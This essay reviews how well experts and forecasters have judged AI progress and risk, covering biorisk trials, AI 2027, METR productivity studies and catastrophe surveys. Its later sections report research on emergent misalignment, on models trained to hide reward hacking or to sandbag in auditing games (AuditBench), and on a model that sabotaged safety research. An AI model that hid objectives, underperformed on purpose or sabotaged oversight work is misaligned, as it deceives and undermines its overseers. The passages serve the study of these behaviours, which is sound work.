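Forecasters have made errors in both directions about AI and biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test uses multiple-choice questions to measure how well someone can troubleshoot complicated laboratory protocols.

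Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* adds that o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own areas. The experts' own forecasts implied that they should be about five times as worried once AI reached that level.

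A later survey suggests that people didn't react that way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts collected after o3 had matched the virologists, from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The group's median estimate of the annual risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. This was a different group from before, judging a slightly broader event, which could also qualify by causing $1 trillion in damage. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with forecasts of the form "if AI can do X, the risk will be Y", because when X happens, people may decide that it was less important than they thought.

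In this case they might have had a point. The main purpose of the later survey was to predict the results of a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some could use the internet, and others could use the internet and the AI models of mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. These were the success rates on all three core tasks:

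| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had expected AI to help novices a lot, but it made no significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off. Much of their error came from greatly overestimating how many novices would succeed *without* AI. People who have done laboratory work for years may have forgotten how hard it is to start. The superforecasters came closer to the actual rates, but they expected AI to double the novices' chances.

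The percentages amount to about five successful people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Its results also don't show what the models of late 2026 would do. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

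AI outscored virologists on a written test years earlier than forecast, but novices who used it did no better in the lab than novices who didn't. In Hogarth's terms, the test is a learning setting that doesn't match the target setting. Someone who watched only the test scores could learn to predict them very well and still misjudge how much AI would help a novice in the lab.

### Grading AI 2027

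*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, which would shorten the time to 16 months.

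The scenario overestimated some measures and underestimated others. It had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. For METR's time horizons, the accuracy of the forecast depends on which trajectory counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the central trajectory in the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory in the published graph, which contained an error.

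Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions and could have been generous, but they don't seem to have chosen the more favorable method. They averaged the results within categories before combining them. If they had weighted every prediction equally, the median would have been 84%. They reported this and explained why they preferred the lower figure.

The qualitative predictions mostly held up too, but politics has been harder to predict. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote alone in 2021. The scenario correctly described chatbots, AI assistants, and models that write notes to themselves as they reason. But it also predicted a much larger surge in AI propaganda than occurred, and an internet split along ideological lines, which didn't happen. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralize its AI companies by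 mid-2026, but they still compete. This looks like fractionated expertise, with forecasters more skilled at predicting the technology than the politics. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine how AI goes. If so, even the forecasters with the best records will face more of the questions they have answered poorly.

### The revisions of 2026

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They estimated the date in three ways, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. All three methods gave similar answers, and the forecasters said they felt somewhat more confident, though still very uncertain.

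Less than three months later, a report from METR changed their minds. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

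The agreement between the three methods in August should probably have been less reassuring, because all three fed into the same larger model and a mistake in that model could affect every answer. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can become confident because their evidence is consistent, even when it isn't good. But the published ranges were wide. Lifland had put a 10% chance on a date before June 2027 and another 10% on a date after October 2070. A large revision to a forecast with a range that wide doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster was badly calibrated.

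The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position even more sharply. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress very soon.

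Others expect a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. In the spring survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert expected AI to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming it happens this century. Those forecasts came before METR's November report.

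These dates are for different events, and a forecast can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers in one large survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some of the 69-year difference reflects the time needed to put a technology to use, but we should still be cautious about comparing one person's date with another's.

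Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings but has second thoughts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli objects that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon master other fields, which may require data that is slow to collect. Another objection is that Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain some of the acceleration. Tadepalli also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported that AI sped up their work, by as much as 12 times in October. Even a sevenfold speedup would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models.

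OpenAI asked its researchers a question more like that, and their answers imply a speedup of only about 1.3. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI's question compared its best AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, while the Anthropic staff reported how much the latest model sped them up. But 12 and 1.3 are so far apart that it is hard to put much weight on either. If the main evidence for a forecast includes people's impressions of their own productivity, any errors in those impressions will carry over into the forecast.

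### Can people learn to forecast AI progress?

Benchmark forecasting meets most of the conditions for learning a skill. Scores tend to follow trends, new models arrive often, and the results are quick and clear. Forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress in 2021 and 2022 had a chance to notice, and by 2025 many of them, or at least the people who answer surveys about AI, were forecasting quite well. These forecasts are usually considered to be based on data, so they don't directly test intuition, but they do show that the environment is regular enough to learn from.

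The trends sometimes break. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Models' scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, so many people expected meaningful progress to take years, but o3 scored over 75% that December. People also sometimes expect breaks that don't happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach an 8-hour time horizon at 50% reliability by August 2025. Progress was faster than the historical rate, but not nearly that fast.

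Should forecasters who keep being surprised by fast progress simply shorten their timelines again? There is a useful rule here. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p today, then p should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give it tomorrow:

p today = expected value of p tomorrow

A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance now, but is sure to give it at least 50% once the next model comes out, should already give it at least 50%. A long run of revisions in the same direction is a sign that forecasters are reacting too slowly. Sarma and colleagues found that estimates from surveys, prediction markets and models had all moved toward earlier dates over the past five years. That is some evidence of underreaction, though the methods are not fully independent, because the forecasters read one another's work and respond to the same news. The shift also doesn't justify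 any particular new date. Only a few of the milestones have resolved, and forecasts of superhuman AI researchers have not yet been tested.

### Underestimating AI is different from underestimating danger

It would be easy to conclude that forecasters who underestimated AI must have underestimated its dangers too. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will have a dangerous capability by 2030, and a 5% chance of disaster if it does. If there is no other route to disaster, their overall estimate is

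0.20 × 0.05 = 1%

When the capability arrives early, the first number becomes 100% and the estimate rises to 5%. By their own reasoning, this person did underestimate the risk. But they may also learn something that lowers the second number, the chance of disaster given the capability. If a laboratory trial persuades them that this chance is only 1%, their overall estimate returns to its original 1%. Early arrival is still concerning because it leaves less time to prepare safeguards, but how concerning depends on the second number, which benchmark scores don't measure.

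People disagree far more about the risk from AI than about whether powerful AI is coming. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's research director described a project with 22 people who held opposing views of AI risk. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Yet the skeptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%, while the worried group put it at 25%. The organizers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides together. On average, the best question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

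Both groups would have been alarmed if an independent evaluator had concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said they would then raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. They gave about a 1% chance that an evaluator would reach this conclusion.

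## Experiments that tested AI experts' judgment

Forecasts about the AI industry take months or years to resolve, and by then so much has changed that it can be hard to tell which belief was wrong. An experiment can test one belief at a time. In early 2025, researchers at METR tested the common belief that AI makes programmers faster.

### Developers who thought AI saved them time

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code is public. On average, they had worked on their project for five years. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers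 could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

The random assignment matters because developers would otherwise use AI for the tasks that suit it, and any comparison would then mix up the effect of AI with differences between the tasks.

The table shows what each group expected for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, and what happened.

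| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Prediction of 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Prediction of 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and later believed that it had saved 20%, but it made them 19% slower. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so the developers were wrong even if the true slowdown was only 2%.

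The outside experts had reason to predict carefully, because the researchers gave them detailed information about the experiment and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction. Earlier studies had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster, but on artificial tasks such as building a very basic web server. The projects in this trial averaged more than a million lines of code, and their developers knew many things about them that nobody had written down.

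The developers could still tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times without AI and 0.64 with it. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down. This looks like fractionated expertise. Developers find out how long a task took when they finish it, but not how long it would have taken if they had made the opposite choice about using AI.

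### Why experience didn't correct them

A developer could in principle learn the effect of AI by comparing the average times of tasks done with and without it. But each developer in the trial completed only about 15 tasks, and these ranged from minutes to hours. Suppose the standard deviation of task times is as large as the average time. If a developer does eight tasks with AI and seven without, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

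√(1/8 + 1/7) ≈ 0.52

or 52% of the time an average task takes. A 19% slowdown would be lost in the noise. The developer would need roughly 220 tasks of each kind before a difference that small stood out clearly. Becker and colleagues could detect it with far fewer because they combined everyone's tasks and adjusted for how long the developers had expected each one to take.

The developers themselves recorded how long they spent on each task. Those records were evidence that they were slower, but nobody could have seen the slowdown by looking back over a few weeks of work.

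Developers could notice how the work felt, and some said it took less effort with AI. Screen recordings showed that when they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Waiting for AI to write code may well feel faster than writing it, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear. They are more confident that overoptimism contributed to the slowdown, because the developers were free to stop using AI and might have done so if they had known it was slowing them down.

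There are reasonable objections to the trial. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, so they may have been slow because they were still learning, although those with experience slowed down by a similar amount and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Several developers said that being in a study had led them to overuse AI. The slowdown was also larger on tasks they already knew how to do, so it might not have appeared in unfamiliar code. These are good reasons not to assume that AI slowed down other programmers in 2025, but they don't explain why the programmers in the trial believed it had sped them up.

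### The follow-up

METR did not find the slowdown again in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both results are also consistent with AI having no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

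METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the experiment was missing the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even on half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If the developer submits only the seven, the measured saving will be 5%, but the average across all ten is about 28%. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

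METR believes the savings are larger partly because of what developers said in conversations and surveys, and the first trial showed how unreliable such impressions can be. The conclusion is still plausible, since the tools had improved and the returning developers' results had moved a long way in the same direction. But even if it is correct, developers may not have become better at judging what AI does for them, because someone who always says that AI saves 20% would have been badly wrong in early 2025 and might have been about right a year later.

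Experts also expected too much from AI in the trial where 153 novices attempted laboratory work. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because techniques such as keeping a sample sterile are easier to learn by watching. The paper also points out that experts write biology benchmark questions in technical language and can spot an AI's wrong answers. The benchmarks may therefore measure AI's usefulness to experts better than its usefulness to novices.

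So forecasters underestimated how fast the test scores of this period's AI would rise, and overestimated how much it would help people in these two trials. Someone who corrected the first mistake by raising their expectations of AI in general would have made the second one worse.

### A result that researchers didn't expect

Experts can also fail to see a danger. In early 2025, a group including Jan Betley and Owain Evans fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice, and chose leading Nazis as guests for an imaginary dinner party. The group called this emergent misalignment. It happened only some of the time, and it mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples had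 asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

Before publishing, the group gave researchers who didn't know the results a long list of plausible experimental findings, including the real ones, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary, quotes Evans's report that these researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans called the exercise a "little survey" and said he didn't know of any theory that had predicted the effect. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, take the experts' failure as a sign that researchers poorly understand how models generalize from their training.

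The survey mixed the real findings with others, which was a good idea because someone asked only whether training a model on insecure code makes it a Nazi sympathizer might guess the answer from the question. But the researchers rated how surprising each finding was instead of giving probabilities, so the survey can't show how well calibrated they were. It also tested them on a result that became famous because it was surprising. Researchers who correctly predict 95 experiments out of 100 will seem to have poor judgment if people ask only about the other five. But those five may matter most for safety, since a company is unlikely to have prepared for a problem its experts don't expect.

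The group hadn't predicted the effect either. Betley explained that they had trained the models for a different project, on whether AI can describe its own learned behavior. When the group asked these models about their alignment with human values, the models rated themselves much lower than expected, so the group checked whether the ratings were accurate.

After the results came out, some people online called them obvious. This is a problem for learning as well as honesty, because people who persuade themselves that they knew all along miss the feedback that surprise provides. A written prediction makes this self-deception harder, but only if it is specific. One commentator, Colin Fraser, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would affect others in unpredictable ways, but was still surprised by the results. *On Emergent Misalignment* gives this prediction only a little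 credit.

Even when experts agree that a result is surprising, they may disagree about whether it is bad news. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, wouldn't have predicted this result and thought it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He reasoned that training on bad code could make a model bad in general only if the model had learned to connect different kinds of goodness, and that this connection might keep AI well behaved for longer. Evans instead stresses the risk that well-intentioned developers could create a misaligned model by accident. The surprise shows that people misunderstood how training works, but it doesn't show whether they had been too worried or too relaxed.

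### Picking the better research idea

AI researchers often have to guess which ideas are worth trying, so they should be well practiced at it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they guess, using ideas from published papers. Each question described two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to get a model to break its rules, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five experts on language models took part, 68% of whom had published on the topic they were judging. Five experts answered each of the 45 questions, taking about nine minutes each.

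The majority of the five chose the winner 22 times out of 45, or 48.9%, which is slightly worse than chance. A test this short could fail to detect modest skill. A group that is right 60% of the time in the long run would score this low or lower in about one of every 12 such tests.

Two other figures are less encouraging than they look. Accuracy rose to 60% when Wen and colleagues counted only the best expert on each topic, but they identified those experts by their scores on the same questions. If five people guessed at random on nine questions, the average number per topic, the top scorer would get about 69% right on average. The experts also agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, similar to the agreement between reviewers at a leading AI conference. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69% of the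 time.

An AI system did better than the experts. On the full set of 1,585 test questions, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time before the researchers fine-tuned it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, and 77% of the time afterward, even though at least one idea in each test question was newer than anything in its original training. On the experts' 45 questions, which were harder, the full system got 29 right (64.4%). Because there were so few questions, the evidence that it beat the experts is weaker than the evidence from the full set.

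The AI system's 77% accuracy shows that descriptions of research ideas contain cues to which one will work. If experts really have little skill at this task, an unpredictable environment doesn't fully explain why. They seem more like the baseball scouts who missed a pattern that statisticians later found. Mathematical complexity is one cue that may mislead them. When the more complex idea was the worse one, the experts often chose it and the AI system did not.

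Feedback is the most likely reason for the difference. The AI saw 6,000 comparisons, each with the correct answer. A human researcher may try a few dozen ideas in several years and rarely learns how the rejected ones would have done. Reading papers helps less than it might, because failed ideas are less likely to be published. The AI's skill also looks more like trained intuition than explicit argument. It learned from the correct answers alone, and it did no better when Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, using its own explanations from cases it had got right.

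People could practice on the same material. At nine minutes each, 6,000 comparisons would take about 900 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work. Even a tenth of that would give them far more feedback than most researchers get. More material is also becoming available. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collects similar comparisons from public leaderboards and uses them to train much smaller models.

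### Looking for planted flaws

Judging whether an AI model is safe is hard to practice because nobody has a list of correct answers. Researchers can make one by planting the flaws themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and other people try to work out what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how work is graded, and the researchers had trained the model to conceal it. Three of the four teams found it. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests, and questioning the models wasn't enough to catch them.

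A team that plays such a game soon learns whether it was right, which almost never happens in a real safety assessment. But each game tests the team's judgment on only one case, and the same people can't play it again once the organizers reveal the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to provide many more cases. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Some flatter every user, some subtly favor Russia's geopolitical interests, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each behavior comes in four versions, because the team used two methods to plant it and two to train the model not to confess.

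The auditors in this case were AI agents. Each questioned a model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and succeeded if any guess was correct. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 in all. Agents that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI write varied text for the model to continue, raised this to 58%.

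People might make some of the agents' mistakes too. One tool was supposed to make the models more honest, but it often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. The agents wasted time on these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. In other audits, the agents misread the right evidence. They saw descriptions of a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the planted behavior, but concluded that it was trying to please the user. An auditor who got the answer after each case could learn to avoid both mistakes.

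### Could this practice build real intuition?

Auditing games give fast, clear feedback, and they could give a lot of practice if researchers keep making new ones. AuditBench's fourteen behaviors are not enough, because after a few rounds a human auditor would start to learn the list and would score higher without becoming a better auditor.

The games would also need models with nothing planted in them. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, so an auditor who always suspects one will always be right, and an auditor can make nine wrong guesses alongside a correct one without penalty. AuditBench therefore provides little evidence about false alarms, as with the studies of nurses. A better exercise would mix flawed and ordinary models and ask auditors for the probability that each one has a serious flaw. Organizers could then calculate Brier scores and find out which auditors to trust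 when they say a model seems fine. But ordinary models have quirks of their own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that an auditor may find a real problem that nobody planted, and it isn't obvious how to score that.

The most serious doubt is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. Fine-tuning a model to have one specific behavior changes a small, recognizable part of its internal workings, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make planted flaws easier to find than flaws that emerge more diffusely. If so, people who practice on planted flaws could become overconfident about finding natural ones.

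AuditBench provides evidence that skill at finding one kind of planted flaw doesn't carry over well to another. Some of its models learned their planted behavior by reading documents that described it, and others from example conversations. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had read documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Someone who had practiced only on the easy group would have learned to rely on tools that barely help on the hard one. Nobody knows which group future frontier models will resemble more.

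Researchers could use emergent misalignment to make the practice more realistic. They can reproduce a mistake that a developer might really make and see what it does to the model, instead of choosing the flaw themselves. Evans described such an experiment to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic put a Claude model through its standard training for coding, but included some tasks where it could cheat. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in ways unrelated to the tasks. When Anthropic had it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Auditors could practice on models like this one, but someone would first have to work out what was wrong with each model in order to grade them.

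Occasionally a flaw that nobody planted comes to light, and researchers can check who had noticed it. Anthropic internally uses "helpful-only" models, which will answer dangerous questions, to measure what its AI could do without safeguards. According to Evans, these models turned out to have some malicious tendencies. Anthropic hadn't intended this, and the people using the models to develop the next generation hadn't noticed it.

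## Surveys of the probability of an AI catastrophe

Researchers have asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The median answers range from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 5, partly because the studies asked different people about different outcomes.

Two of the studies are the 2022 tournament and the follow-up project with 22 people who held opposing views of AI risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own answers.

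| Study | Who answered | When | Outcome | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament | Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Same | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Follow-up project | 11 worried experts | April–May 2023 | AI causes extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years | 2100 | Median 20% |
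| Follow-up project | 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters | April–May 2023 | Same | 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 of the AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | No date | Median 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 34 to 163 experts per risk | September–November 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

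### Different catastrophes

The Delphi study has by far the lowest threshold for a catastrophe, though its result sounds the most alarming because it covers only five years. The tournament's questions about catastrophes short of extinction used a threshold of about 800 million deaths. In the Delphi study, an AI failure that cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues had considered a threshold of $10 billion, but some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They note that earlier forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

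The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16%. The Delphi medians were probably lower than the means too.

It is tempting to combine the 18 risks into one overall probability. If each had a 10% chance and they were unrelated, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

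1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But the categories overlap. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", the two risks rated most likely (21.5% and 21%). If all 18 risks always occurred together, the overall chance would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for an overall probability, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

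After five years, we will be able to check some of these forecasts by counting deaths and financial losses, although people may argue about whether AI caused them. But the 10% figures assume that companies and governments take no additional measures against these risks. If they do take some, five years without a catastrophe will be weak evidence about whether the experts were right, because the measures may have prevented one. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective measures, their estimates fell for every risk, but none fell below 5%.

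### Months of argument

The tournament's participants all answered the same question about extinction, so differences in definition can't explain why the AI experts' median of 3% was eight times the superforecasters'. People within each group also disagreed a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the median runs from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. These intervals show how much the median might change with a different sample, not the range of individual answers. But a median can only move that far if people's answers are far apart, so 3% doesn't represent a shared view among AI experts.

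Specialists in nuclear weapons and biological threats gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from AI, much closer to the AI experts' figure than to the superforecasters'. Knowledge of AI may therefore have mattered less than whatever separates specialists in catastrophe from generalist forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that both high and low estimates partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, not only knowledge of each technology.

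Neither side changed its views much in four months of discussion, despite the rewards for persuasion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be.

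The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias, because we would also expect it from someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable. The second is harder to explain that way, and may come from spending time with like-minded people. However, because the deadline is so distant, a forecaster who gives a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2100 is no more likely to be held accountable for it than one who gives 20%.

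Perhaps the participants didn't engage enough. About half of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the follow-up project partly to test this explanation. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31, and each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The fall wasn't all due to persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

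### What the two sides disagreed about

Both the worried group and the skeptics expected powerful AI this century, but they disagreed widely about what would happen next. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the skeptics. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

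These disagreements came from different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Both starting points are reasonable, but neither fits AI very well. Most of the slow changes in history did not involve anything more intelligent than people, and unlike those mammals, people are building the AI themselves and can test it first.

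The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. Long arguments can go wrong at any step, but a demonstration may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

The groups were much closer on a question about the next thousand years that also included very low human well-being and large falls in population. The worried group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon things could go badly wrong, though we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the longer period rather than the broader definition.

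Even the best question resolving by 2030 would on average close only about one percentage point of the gap, which is less strange than it sounds. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%. Those are big changes, but they average out to the original estimate, as sensible revisions should:

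0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

The same is true for a skeptic. If the two sides agree on how likely an event is, learning whether it happens will on average leave the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe unchanged, as long as the worried side remains the more worried one. A question can be expected to narrow that gap only if the two sides make different predictions about it, and most of their disagreement was about later events.

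One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following people whose reasoning you trust can be sensible, since they may have learned something new. But it also makes 11 similar estimates from people who trust one another weaker evidence than 11 independent ones.

### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks and the answers should therefore be similar. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

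Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as including the time it takes to adopt AI, but both questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, though some may have thought about adoption anyway. The occupation question also came after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people how much a job involves. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right.

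A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some people named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and others gave the probability for particular years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34.

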